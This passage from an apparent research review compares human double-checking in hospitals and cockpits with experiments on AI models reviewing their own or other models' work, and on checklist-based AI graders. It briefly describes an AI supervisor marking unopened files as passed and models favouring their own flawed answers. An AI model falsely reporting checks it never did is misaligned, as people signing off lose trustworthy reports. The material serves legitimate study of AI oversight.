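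The primed checks made no detectable difference. Observers found 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 per 100 without. The rates are high because the study counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error, except in timing. After adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and conditions, the result is compatible with anything from 35% lower odds of an error to 21% higher odds. The study could have missed a moderate benefit, because the group without a full double check had only 231 doses and doses were not assigned to it at random.

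Nurses could choose whether to ask for a second check on the other 1,577 doses. They asked for one on 26% of these, again almost always a primed check, and the odds of an error were 29% lower when they did. People may check more attentively when they have a reason for doubt, and nurses with less than two years' experience did ask more often. But the nurses who asked may also have been more careful in general.

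Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time. Westbrook and colleagues estimated that this time would cost the hospital about 2.7 million Australian dollars a year.

The study included only 36 independent checks under the mandatory policy, too few to test whether independence helps. A randomised simulation published in March 2026 tested this with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. The nurses worked in pairs to prepare medicines containing planted errors, sometimes with a single check and sometimes with an independent double check. Independent double checks caught 77.7% of the errors, compared with 66.3% for single checks.

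This gain is real but much smaller than two independent checkers should achieve. If each nurse misses 33.7% of errors and the misses are independent, both should miss only 11%, but 22% escaped. In the escape formula from the theory of layered checks, a 22% escape rate corresponds to a ρ of about 0.49, assuming that each nurse works as well in a pair as alone.

That assumption fails for some of them. Nurses with less than five years' experience found 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. Psychologists call this social loafing, where people put less effort into a shared task. For these nurses, the second check roughly made up for the lost effort. Pairs caught 67% of errors and single checkers caught 73%, a difference that may be due to chance. Experienced nurses caught 63% of errors alone and 83% in pairs. The extra check took about five minutes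 per set of medicines.

The ρ of 0.49 therefore reflects two problems. Some errors are hard for everyone to catch, and some checkers relax because another check is coming. Measuring the first checker alone will miss the second problem, which appears only when the checker knows another check will follow.

Evidence on priming itself is more limited. In a simulation by Douglass and colleagues, 43 pairs of nurses faced one wrong dose and one wrong drug. Among pairs assigned to double checks, 33% caught the wrong dose and all caught the wrong drug, compared with 9% and 54% in the single-check group. Independent double checks caught both errors more often than primed ones did. However, only the double-check group handled insulin, and nurses may take more care with it. In some pairs, the first nurse voiced a concern and the second wrongly reassured them.

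A 2019 systematic review of double-checking found only 13 relevant studies and rated three as good. One of the three linked double checks to fewer errors, one found no significant link, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the policy. In one of the weaker studies, nurses in the double-check group reported their own errors anonymously, while researchers searched medical records for the other group's errors. This would make double-checking look better than it is, because people report fewer errors than a search finds.

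The reviewers found insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces errors. In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices agreed that good studies were lacking but still recommended independent checks in selected cases. The 2026 simulation partly supports both positions. An independent check can find more errors, but a hospital that requires one for most doses will probably get primed checks instead.

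### Specific and vague items

The wording of a checklist affects which errors people find. In a simulation of outpatient chemotherapy, ten nurses used two checklists to check infusion pumps that another nurse had set up. The old list had a general instruction at the top to compare the drug label with the patient's wristband. The new list made this a separate item and told nurses to compare the name and record number. Nurses caught 15% of wrong-patient errors with the old list and 80% with the new one.

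Both lists also included an item for checking the label against the doctor's order, but it didn't specify which details to compare. Nurses caught 45% of these mismatches with one list and 60% with the other, a difference that could be due to chance. Both lists had specific items for the pump's settings, and nurses caught 80–90% of the errors in those settings.

The new list was also meant to help nurses catch mistakes in the order itself, such as an unsuitable dose for that patient. It had a large stop sign, a reminder of the general rules for giving medicines, and a question about whether the order made sense. Nurses caught none of these mistakes with either list. Finding them required knowledge of chemotherapy that neither the labels nor the reminders provided. The earlier distinction between small errors and errors of judgement also applies to people.

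The experiment also tested a way to make the checks more independent. The designers of the old list wanted nurses to copy the values from the pump before looking at the order. But its first two items, total dose and duration, appeared only on the label and the order, so nurses looked there first and knew what to expect from the pump. The new list followed the sequence of the pump's screens, but nurses did not catch more pump errors with it. The researchers suspected that they had only moved the bias to the next step, where nurses compared the copied values against the order and again saw what they expected.

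The study included only ten nurses, who already knew the old list from their unit but used the new one only in a short simulation. Still, the wrong-patient result is large, and it came from a one-line change to the text.

Software engineers have studied giving each reviewer a different job. To inspect a requirements document, which describes what a program must do, several people usually read it separately and then meet to pool the faults they found. They either read without a set method or share one checklist. In scenario-based reading, each reviewer instead follows a different procedure to search for a particular class of fault. Porter, Votta and Basili (1995), in *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, hypothesised that scenario-based reading would find significantly more faults than a shared checklist, and ran a replicated experiment comparing the methods.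 Porter and Votta later repeated the comparison with professionals.

The argument about checklist coverage implies that reviewers who follow different procedures may catch errors that the others miss. But each kind of error may then have only one reviewer looking for it, and if that reviewer misses one, nobody else is checking. Dividing the work this way makes more sense when the main risk is a kind of error that nobody looks for than when it is careless reading.

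### Cockpit checklists

Pilots have used checklists for much longer than surgeons, but much of the research on cockpit checklists examines how crews use them rather than how many errors they prevent. Degani and Wiener's *Cockpit Checklists* reports a field study of flight-deck checklists and notes that investigators often cite a misused or skipped checklist as a major factor in accidents. Their earlier report for NASA drew on observations of 42 crews, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (1991). AIN's *Best Practices in Checklist Design Account for Human Limitations* (2023) recounts that the NASA research found both faults in the lists' physical design and social reasons why pilots misused or skipped them.

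In the challenge-and-response method, one pilot reads out a checklist item and the other replies with its state. Each pilot can hear whether the other has skipped an item, but can't tell from a reply whether the other looked at the instrument. A pilot who has set the flaps correctly on a thousand flights can answer "set" from habit. Requiring the actual value, such as the flap angle, makes it harder to answer without looking, although a pilot who knows the usual value can recite that too.

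Cockpit procedures also differ in whether the crew reads an item before or after acting on it. With "do-verify", pilots complete a group of steps and then use the list to confirm them. With "challenge-do-verify", they read each item, carry it out and confirm it before moving to the next. According to PRISM's *Cockpit Checklist Fundementals* (2023), most US operators use do-verify for normal procedures and challenge-do-verify for emergencies. The US regulator tells its inspectors not to approve do-verify for emergencies unless the operator has substantial evidence that it works there.

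The worker in the training run used do-verify, writing the whole configuration file before filling in the checklist. This is faster, and it is acceptable when a later check can still catch a mistake before it does harm. For a step that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of a dataset, the aviation rule suggests confirming each item as the work proceeds.

### What carries over to AI reviewers

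The surgical results are a poor basis for predicting how much an AI supervisor would help. Much of the WHO checklist reminds people to do something, such as give antibiotics, whereas the supervisor looks for mistakes in finished work. Part of the surgical benefit may also have come from team members talking to one another, which has no obvious equivalent when two models exchange a form.

Several of the reasons people check badly also don't apply to models. A model doesn't get tired at the end of a shift, get called away to another patient, or need a senior colleague's approval. A very long checklist might still reduce its accuracy, and a prompt that says the work has already been corrected might have some of the effect that a confident senior nurse has on a colleague. But a team can change these inputs more easily than a hospital can change its workload or hierarchy.

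Priming is more likely to carry over to AI supervisors because it depends on what information the checker has. The worker's "observed" column corresponds to the first nurse's answer, so a supervisor that reads it before opening the file is doing a primed check. The Sydney hospital could not enforce independence with a written policy, since two nurses at the same bedside can always talk, but software can enforce it by withholding the column until the supervisor has recorded its own reading.

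In the chemotherapy experiment, nurses may have copied the pump's values correctly and then overlooked the mismatch with the order. This suggests also automating the comparison in the AI workflow. The supervisor can extract the value from the file, and a deterministic check can compare it with the brief, so no model has to notice the difference between 0.0002 and 0.00002.

Vague checklist items may also cause problems for AI reviewers. "Check the configuration" leaves a model, like a nurse, to decide what to compare, while "compare the learning rate on line 4 with the brief" specifies it. The size of the effect could be very different for models and nurses, because a model may know many common defects that a busy nurse would not think of. Experiments that give AI reviewers different checklists can measure the effect.

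An AI supervisor can also tick an item without checking it, by writing "pass" for a file it never opened. The completed form would look the same as one a nurse had countersigned without checking, though the cause would not be boredom. The AI workflow has the advantage that software can record which files the supervisor opened and reject verdicts on any others. This record would not prove that the supervisor read the right line correctly, and there is no similar record of where the person who signs off looked before signing.

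## Planted-error experiments with AI reviewers

The simplest form of review is to ask a model to check its own work. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this by having models criticise their own answers and then answer again, and the answers got worse. GPT-4's accuracy on a sample of school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of self-correction and to 89.0% after two. Earlier papers had reported gains, but they used the answer key to decide when to stop, so a model could not change an answer that was already right. GPT-4 reached 97.5% when the key was used this way. When GPT-3.5 corrected itself without the key, it turned right answers into wrong ones more often than the reverse.

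### Errors that seem to come from someone else

A model may leave its own mistake uncorrected because it lacks the relevant knowledge or because it fails to use knowledge it has. To separate the two, *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) put the same wrong statement either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, and let the model continue. Fourteen open models that don't reason at length before answering recovered much less often when the mistake was in their own reply. Their average "blind spot", the proportional drop in recovery rate, was 64.5%. For example, a model that recovered from 80% of the user's mistakes but only 28% of its own would have a blind spot of 65%.

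Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake removed 89.3% of the blind spot, which suggests the models mostly had the knowledge they needed. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training examples, which rarely show a mistake followed by its correction. Reasoning models, which train on text full of corrections, had a small or negative blind spot.

The 64.5% figure applies to mistakes that the researcher inserted. Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, then presented them as someone else's. The models caught only 4.3–10.8% of these, so changing the apparent author helps a model catch only a small part of what it misses in real work.

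*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) found a similar effect in agents. The agents rarely named and rejected a wrong claim when it was labelled as their own earlier thought, but often did so when the same words were labelled as coming from a user, a tool or a stored memory. Relabelling the claim did not make their final answers more accurate, because the agents had often worked out the right answer without mentioning the mistake. A supervisor still needs to report the mistake, because the person signing off can act only on mistakes it reports.

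*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the workflow. Models wrote fixes for software bugs and rated how likely each fix was to be correct, and the researchers then ran the official tests. When the fix appeared in a new context, a working fix got a higher rating than a failing one about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the model rated its fix in the next turn of the same conversation, and to 89% when it rated the fix in the same reply. The ratings rose mainly for fixes that didn't work.

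Telling the model who had written the code made little difference. In a related test on insecure code, average ratings typically stayed within half a point on a ten-point scale, whatever the prompt said about the author. Hiding the worker's name from the supervisor therefore achieves little if the supervisor still has the worker's conversation. Letting the model reason more did not consistently help either.

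Some evidence counts against a general bias in models towards their own work. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) tested whether a model is less willing than a fresh one to accept a software-verified correction to its own draft, and found that the effect was weak or absent across four models. The clearest earlier evidence of self-preference came from models scoring the quality of free-form text, which leaves more room for taste. A checklist item with one expected value looks more like the verifiable case.

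### Nine hundred reviews

These experiments vary how a model is shown its own work. Song's *When Does a Second Model Help?*, from October 2026, compares a new session of the same model with a different model. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. According to the study's logs, other sessions of that model then planted 150 errors, one of each of five types in every text. Some were small errors of the kind the workflow is meant to catch. For example, a function that counted business days included Saturdays, a login tutorial used the same signing key for two kinds of token, and a talk credited OpenAI with a protocol that Anthropic had created.

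Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the work in four of the ten review conditions: in the session that had produced it, in that session a second time, in a new session with the original request, and in a new session with only the text. The last is the strict form of fresh-context review. The other six conditions used GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro or the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with and without the request. Each condition covered all 30 texts three times, for 900 sessions in total. The analysis excludes 44 sessions, 30 from one run with doubtful records and 14 in which the call failed.

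| Reviewer | What it had besides the text | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Request | 28.6% | 38.4% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Nothing | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Nothing | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, new session | Nothing | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, same session | Whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Nothing | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |
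| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Request | 30.6% | 24.9% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Request | 35.1% | 20.0% | 24.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, new session | Request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, second pass in same session | Conversation and first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The F1 figures are averages over sessions, so they differ slightly from the harmonic mean of the other two columns.

The best cross-model condition scored 32.3%, against 28.6% for fresh-context review by Claude. This difference is not statistically significant, though the study is too small to show that the two are equal. Of the nine conditions Song compared with fresh-context review, only the second pass in the same session differed significantly, and it was worse.

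All ten conditions did badly in absolute terms. The best reviewer found about two in five of the planted errors. Roughly seven in ten of its flags matched no planted error, though some of those flags may have pointed to real defects.

Seeing the original request didn't help any reviewer much, and three of the four models scored lower with it, though these differences could be due to chance. This isn't a good reason to withhold the brief from a supervisor, because most of the planted errors could be recognized as wrong or contradictory without the request, unlike October's folder in the invented training run. The request was also just the prompt that had produced the text, without a list of expected values.

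### What the second reviewer adds

A team that pays for two reviews wants them to find different errors, but two reviewers with the same F1 may find the same ones. In the first run, the fresh Claude session matched 56 of the 150 planted errors, and GPT-5.4, working from the text alone, matched 64. Both matched 35 of the same errors, so together they matched 85 (56.7%). Two fresh Claude sessions together matched 64 (42.7%), which is 14 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 22.0).

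The first Claude run found 56 errors. A second Claude run found 8 that the first had missed, while GPT-5.4 found 29 such errors. But the first run was unusually good. The other two Claude runs found only 37 and 29 errors, so each had fewer to contribute than GPT-5.4, regardless of overlap with the first run.

Pairing GPT-5.4 with itself is a fairer test of whether using different models helps. On the 29 texts for which neither review failed, two GPT-5.4 reviews together matched 76 of 145 errors, while one GPT-5.4 review and one Claude review matched 82. The gain is 4.1 percentage points, with an interval from −2.1 to 10.3, so there may be no real improvement. The mixed pair may have beaten two Claude reviews because the second reviewer was a different model, a stronger one, or both.

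The mixed pair also found fewer errors than two independent reviewers would. If their misses were independent, GPT-5.4 would find about 64/150 of the 56 errors that Claude found, or about 24, but it found 35. Together they would find 56 + 64 − 24, or about 96 errors, but they found 85, so about 11 more errors escaped both than would escape independent reviewers. This corresponds to a ρ of about 0.31 in the escape formula from the theory of layered checks.

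That is lower than the 0.56 between leading models that chose the better of two responses, but the tasks are too different to conclude that review makes models more independent. The figure also comes from only one pairing of runs. Across all pairings, a Claude review plus a GPT-5.4 review matched 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors, and two Claude reviews matched 30.0% to 42.7%. The reported results, 56.7% and 42.7%, are the highest in each range.

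Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the total number of errors caught from 85 to 87. All three models missed the remaining 63. More reviewers of this kind would probably catch few of those, so a team would do better to change what the reviewers look for or what evidence they have.

### Which errors, and in which texts

Whether an error was found depended more on its type than on the reviewer. The table shows the share of each error type that each of four reviewers found. The reviewers were Claude in a new session and three other models that were shown the request.

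| Type of planted error | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | 48% | 58% | 48% | 35% |
| Internal contradiction | 37% | 53% | 38% | 33% |
| Unsuitable for its setting | 13% | 26% | 9% | 9% |
| Likely to mislead the reader | 19% | 34% | 16% | 7% |
| Something missing | 19% | 21% | 14% | 17% |

Wrong facts and contradictions are the error types most like a wrong setting or a misspelled name, and every reviewer found more of these than of any other type. Omissions were hard for all of them, because a reviewer has to think of a safeguard before it can notice that the safeguard is missing. The fourth type is less clear, because Song describes it as "recoverability gaps" in this paper and as reader misinterpretation in an earlier one.

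Results also differed by kind of text. On tutorials, all six cross-model conditions had a higher F1 (30.1–42.1%) than any of the four same-model ones (17.4–24.5%). On code, the order reversed, and the fresh Claude session scored 40.7% against 37.2% for GPT-5.4 with the request. Presentation scripts showed no clear pattern. GPT-5.4 scored 25.8% without the request and 15.4% with it, while Claude scored 20.7%.

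Claude's lead on code came from raising fewer false alarms. GPT-5.4 found slightly more of the errors in the code (40.0% against 36.7%), but its precision was 35.6% against Claude's 46.9%. A team about to start an expensive run might reasonably prefer GPT-5.4 despite its lower F1, because it missed fewer errors. None of these differences between types and texts was tested for significance, and each kind of text had only ten examples.

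Gemini 2.5 Flash was the weakest outside reviewer. With the request, it scored 24.0%, below Claude reviewing its own work in the same session, so being a different model did not make up for its weakness as a reviewer. Its flags were more precise than any other reviewer's, but it found only a fifth of the errors. Its short, fairly accurate list would therefore give the person signing off a false sense that the work was in good order.

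Using a different model as the reviewer also creates false alarms when the reviewer has gaps in its knowledge. Song attributed 187 of the cross-model reviewers' 1,995 unmatched flags to such gaps. In 136 of those, the reviewer said that a feature or tool did not exist, apparently because it was familiar to the model that wrote the text but not to the reviewer. These counts are rough because they come from an automatic keyword search that nobody checked. Attaching a list of the tools in use to the brief might prevent many of these flags.

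The person can't rely on the reviewer's severity labels to sort good flags from bad. Cross-model reviewers marked 70% of their correct flags as major or critical, but also 55% of their unmatched ones. Claude's labels were more informative: it marked 55% of its correct flags and 28% of its unmatched ones as major or critical. Someone who read only the serious flags from a cross-model reviewer would miss 30% of its correct findings and still read more than half of its unmatched flags.

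### Looking again in the same session

The clearest result is that Claude had a lower F1 when asked to check a text again in the same session (21.7%) than when it checked the text in a new session (28.6%). The repeat check also had lower precision than the first pass, 21.0% against 26.2%.

Part of the drop may come from the prompt, which told the model to focus on parts it had not pointed out before. A reviewer that follows this instruction will repeat fewer of its correct findings and search places where there may be no errors. But even combined, the two passes matched only 53 errors in the first run, compared with 64 for two fresh sessions. Replacing the second pass with a GPT-5.4 review brought the total to 77.

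Whether a fresh session beats a single review in the original session is much less certain. The four same-model conditions come from Song's *Cross-Context Review*. Its first version, in March 2026, reported that a fresh session beat all three alternatives, but it tested only the first of three runs. In that run, fresh-context review had an F1 of 37.2% and same-session review had 25.7%. In the second run, same-session review did better, with 28.6% against 25.0%.

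The third run of same-session review scored 19.4%, but its records were suspect. In 92% of cases, the wording of a finding also appeared in the script that wrote the result files, so it was impossible to confirm that a model had produced it. A revised version of the paper leaves this run out, which reduces the advantage over a single self-review to 1.5 points, no longer a significant difference (p = 0.26). The advantage over a new session with the request also loses significance (p = 0.057). Only the second-pass result remains significant (p = 0.004). All three results would have been significant with the suspect run included.

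Song also describes how fresh sessions reviewed the paper. The first found 15 errors, including numbers in the abstract that did not match the tables. Another session, focused on the references, found that 7 of the 15 entries had invented or incorrect author names. The first reviewer had checked the numbers and the argument but not whether the cited people existed. This is only an anecdote, but it involves the kind of small error that the workflow should catch. The second review had a narrower task as well as a new session.

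### How far to trust the numbers

*When Does a Second Model Help?* has one author, who used AI tools for the experiment, the analysis and much of the writing. The author is unusually open about the paper's weaknesses, several of which affect the main comparison.

Every score depends on an automatic matcher that nobody checked by hand. The matcher accepts a finding if its line number matches, so a reviewer that flagged the right line for the wrong reason would get credit. It also compares the wording of each finding with a description in Korean, but 20 of the 30 fresh Claude reviews in the first run were in English, while the other reviewers wrote mostly in Korean. The matcher may therefore have missed some of Claude's correct findings, which would make GPT-5.4 look better relative to Claude.

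The records of the same-model reviews contain no raw model output, only a transcription by the session that ran the experiment. Song describes the remaining runs as unverified rather than clean. GPT-5.4 ran in a program that could read files in its working folder, and there is no record of which folder that was. None of its findings mentions the list of planted errors, but this doesn't rule out that it had access to the list.

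Reviewer strength is the larger problem, because the design can't separate its effect from the effect of using a different model. GPT-5.4 was the strongest outside reviewer and came from a newer generation than the two Gemini models. One model wrote all the texts, so there is no reverse test in which Claude reviews GPT-5.4's work as an outsider.

Song looked for support in an older public dataset of 900 model responses, 649 of them with errors. Adding a review by a different model raised recall by 0.5 points more than adding a second review by the same model, with an interval from −1.2 to 2.2. The same-model reviews differed only in their prompts, and the models date from early 2024, so this is weak evidence against the main result.

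Planted errors also differ from the worker's own mistakes, which it has already failed to notice and which another session of the same model may well overlook too. Khullar and colleagues also found that the bias towards work in the same conversation mostly disappeared when another model had written the code. If reviewers treat a planted error as another model's work, experiments like Song's may underestimate the benefit of both a fresh session and a different model.

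### Errors that the models made themselves

Experiments with natural errors give some support to this suspicion. In a study of 37 models, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (*When Does Verification Pay Off?*, 2025) had models check answers to questions in mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge. They measured how much more often an answer was right if the checker had accepted it. The gain was smallest when a model checked its own answers, larger when it checked those of another model in the same family, and largest when it checked those of a model from a different family. The more a checker's own solutions resembled those under review, the more wrong answers it accepted.

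Strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers, possibly because they had already done so while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the answers from one such family, compared with 1–2% in two older ones. Outside checkers helped more in mathematics and logic than with factual recall, where verifying an answer requires knowing the fact.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) found the same tendency in questions about medical images. Models favoured their own answers over other models' answers, and on average this preference was stronger when the answers were wrong. Repeated misreading of the same image would explain that difference, but a general preference for their own style would not.

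However, a model may miss its own errors because they are hard to find, not because it has a blind spot for them. On hard mathematics problems in *Hard2Verify* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at finding errors in its own solutions than in those of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, which suggests that Gemini's errors were harder to find. All three models caught errors most easily in the solutions of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of them, and Claude Sonnet 4 could not identify errors in the stronger models' solutions.

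*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct comparison of which model should review which. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 wrote programs for the same 116 competition problems, then each reviewed its own programs and the other's. The reviewer read the problem and the draft but could not run any code. It returned a final program, which was scored on hidden tests.

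| Draft by | Drafts that passed | After review by Claude Opus 4.7 | After review by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83 | 104 (26 fixed, 5 broken) | 98 (21 fixed, 6 broken) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 | 106 (3 fixed, 3 broken) | 96 (3 fixed, 13 broken) |

Review by either model improved GPT-5.5's drafts. Even self-review repaired 21 of the 33 failures, a very different result from the one Huang and colleagues reported three years earlier. One of Claude's repairs only removed formatting marks that had prevented the tests from reading the program.

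GPT-5.5 was no better than Claude at finding the errors in Claude's drafts, and each repaired 3 of the 10 failures. GPT-5.5 also broke 13 working programs, in one case by replacing a correct method with a faulty one. Xiang and colleagues suggest that it tended to start again when unsure, though they did not measure this. They recommend having Claude review GPT-5.5's drafts rather than the reverse, but Claude working alone passed more problems than any pair that began with a GPT-5.5 draft. As in Song's experiment, the more helpful reviewer was also the stronger programmer, which confounds the result.

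The 13 broken programs also support the case for a supervisor that can flag but not edit. The reviewer in this experiment had to return a program every time, so it never had to decide separately whether to intervene. The critic's prompt in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) separates that decision from rewriting. It tells the critic not to assume the answer is right or wrong, to report an error only if it can identify a specific one, and not to write a new answer.

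### Planted defects in manuscripts

Another planted-error test compares an AI reviewer with ordinary software instead of a second model. *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (2026) inserted 27 defects into material for medical papers. A model given one general review prompt found 11. A set of deterministic software checks found all 27 and raised no false alarms on clean material.

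The model caught 5 of 6 wrongly named reporting standards, but only 1 of 9 breaches of style conventions and 1 of 5 defects in generated code. The software's perfect score is less impressive because its checks targeted these same classes of defect. The model was also at a disadvantage, since a reviewer reading the prose largely cannot see defects in the code or the bibliography file. A supervisor with access to those files, or with a specific list of things to check, might have found more.

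*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) planted contradictions in scientific manuscripts, for example by changing a number in the abstract to disagree with the results or rewriting a figure's description so that it no longer matched the figure. Some of the errors were visible only in the figures. A model proposed the changes, and a later check confirmed that a reviewer could detect each one from the material. Without that check, researchers may count an error as missed when the reviewer never had the evidence to find it.

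## Experiments on checklists, misconfigurations and spelling mistakes

Song's reviewers worked from a general prompt and found at most about two in five of the planted errors. Reviewers usually find more errors with a checklist, but they also raise more false alarms, especially if the checklist asks for things the task doesn't require.

### Review with and without a checklist

Much of the research on checklists comes from automatic grading, where one model marks another's answers. *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) replaced rating scales with yes-or-no questions, because models interpret the same scale differently. This raised average agreement across 12 grading models by 0.45, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. But models with the same blind spot can agree on a wrong answer, so this result doesn't show that the graders became more accurate.

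*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) compared models' grades with human ones. Eight models graded answers without a checklist, with a checklist every time, or with a checklist only when their repeated verdicts disagreed. GPT-4o wrote the checklists in six ways, one of which used the prompts from TICK, an earlier method that generates a checklist for each task.

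When the models chose the better of two answers, six of the eight did worst with no checklist. Using checklists selectively made a statistically significant difference in 20 of 48 combinations of model and checklist type. When the models scored single answers from 1 to 5, selective use made no significant difference in any combination. The human experts' scores on that task correlated with each other only weakly to moderately (0.35 to 0.52), so there was no firm standard that a checklist could help the models match.

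Checklists help more clearly when reviewers are looking for definite faults. *iCodeReviewer* (2025) reviews code for security flaws using a separate prompt for each kind of flaw. Replacing these prompts with a single question about whether the code had a security issue reduced recall from 62.7% to 43.3%, while precision stayed at about 75%. Separate prompts may also give the model more chances to find a flaw, so their specific wording may not explain the whole difference.

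In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested checklists on work with known errors. They built 12 imitation cloud systems, each with two planted security weaknesses, and prepared reports on them. Some reports were correct. Others had one flaw: a missed weakness, an invented weakness, a weakness attributed to the wrong part of the system, or an exaggerated impact. A Claude model compared each report with a full inventory of the system, and a report passed only if the model answered yes to every checklist item.

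Without a checklist, all three Claude models in the study passed every correct report, but they also passed 75–100% of the reports that missed a weakness, since they hadn't been told to check for completeness. With a checklist of six handwritten items, Claude Sonnet 5.5 caught every flawed report and still passed 96% of the correct ones. With only the first two items, it caught 52% of the flawed reports, and with the first four, it caught 74%.

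The same six items worked equally well when written as a paragraph, so the benefit came from telling the model what to check, not from the list format. The person who wrote the items knew which weaknesses the researchers had planted, so the 100% is the result for a list that covers every error, and a real list will cover fewer.

The experiment also addresses a worry from the theory of layered checks, that a supervisor may read a longer list less carefully. Moving an item between a shorter and a longer list changed 2.1–3.5% of the model's answers, about the same as rerunning the same list (up to 3.2%). The longest list had 12 items, so this is weak evidence about lists of a hundred.

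### False alarms from added items

Asgari and colleagues also had Claude Opus 5.5 write 12 checklist items for each system from that system's inventory. These items caught every flawed report too, but passed only 4% of the correct ones. Nearly all the false alarms came from items that required something outside the task, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access.

False alarms add up over a checklist, as they do over a chain of gates. If ten sensible items each wrongly fail 5% of correct work, independently of one another, only about 60% of correct work passes all ten, even though no single item would look faulty.

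The researchers repeated the test with general-purpose checklists on two datasets that people had labelled. One contains summaries of conversations, labelled as consistent or inconsistent with the conversation. The other contains news summaries and answers to questions, labelled as faithful to their source text or as including unsupported statements.

| Items on the checklist | Consistent summaries passed | Inconsistent summaries caught | Faithful texts passed | Unfaithful texts caught |
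|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | 76.0% | 80.6% | 88.1% |
| 3 | 86.3% | 77.4% | 77.5% | 92.5% |
| 6 | 79.5% | 80.8% | 55.6% | 96.2% |
| 10 | 76.7% | 83.6% | 41.2% | 95.0% |

In the second dataset, the first three checklist items provided most of the benefit. Expanding the checklist from three items to ten raised the share of unfaithful texts caught by 2.5 percentage points but lowered the share of faithful texts passed by 36 points. More than half of the 40 faithful answers to questions failed an item that forbade any conclusion beyond what the source directly supported. Answering a question from several passages usually takes light inference, which the human labellers had accepted.

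The rule for combining items also affects how many correct reports pass. One of the model-written lists passed 5.6% of correct reports when every item had to pass, and 69.4% when one failure was allowed. Allowing one failure would be dangerous in the training run, where a learning rate ten times too high fails only one row. The workflow avoids this choice because it sends a failed row to the person instead of automatically rejecting the work.

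A team that tests its checklist mostly on planted errors may not notice the false alarms. The same model-written list caught 98.6% of flawed reports. It would be 89% accurate on a test set in which 90% of the reports were flawed, but only 52% accurate on one split evenly between flawed and sound reports.

### Who writes the items, and how they word them

Model-written checklists can include unsuitable items and omit needed ones. *ExpertLongBench* (2025) examined lists that GPT-4o wrote for grading expert documents. Some items were subjective, such as whether a legal summary was "neutral". Another was whether a legal expert had reviewed the summary, which a grader can't tell from the text. The lists also left out items that human experts had included, such as the conjugate acid and base in a chemistry task.

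Asking a model to improve a checklist can make it worse. Asgari and colleagues had models review the handwritten items for gaps and ambiguity over four rounds. The share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6% and 11% in two runs with Opus, and to 64% with Sonnet. The models had mostly added requirements that reports include advice on fixing the weaknesses.

Having a model test its own list didn't reveal the problem. In a separate attempt to repair one of the model-written lists, Opus wrote sample reports and the verdict each should get, and the grader agreed on at least 71 of 72. But Opus had included the unnecessary advice in the reports it meant to pass. One revision based on 36 reports labelled as right or wrong raised the share of correct reports that passed from 6% to more than 80%, and the revised list still caught every wrong report caught before.

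To find out which items were useful, the researchers divided one point for each failed report equally among the items that had failed it. The points count as credit if the report was flawed and as blame if it was correct. Each item's share equals its Shapley value, a standard way in game theory to divide a joint result among the players. If items A and B both fail a flawed report, each gets half a point, and the report still fails if either one is deleted. Deleting both lets the report through, so the team has to recalculate after each deletion.

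The models deleted 186 items during their reviews. Of these, 78 were each the only item that caught at least one flawed report, and only 2 had any blame. Limiting the models to deleting or merging items did little damage in the security task, but in one of the human-labelled datasets it still reduced the share of correct work that passed. All the reviewers were Claude models, so models from other families may add different demands.

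Models write better items when they have a good source. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) had a model extract grading items for research plans from published papers, and machine learning experts approved 84% of the items. In early experiments, scores were also better grounded when the grader listed the guidelines a plan violated than when it gave a yes-or-no answer or a number. In the workflow, a model could draft the items from the brief, and the researcher could delete any that the brief doesn't support.

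Checklist wording matters for AI models much as it did for the nurses checking infusion pumps. In *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues, 2026), five AI models applied a 21-item checklist to 38 studies of post-traumatic stress. The checklist assesses how well researchers report a particular kind of statistical analysis. One item asked whether a paper gave the number of cases per group "for all models tested". The AI models often found the numbers for one statistical model and answered yes, while the human expert answered no because the numbers for the others were missing.

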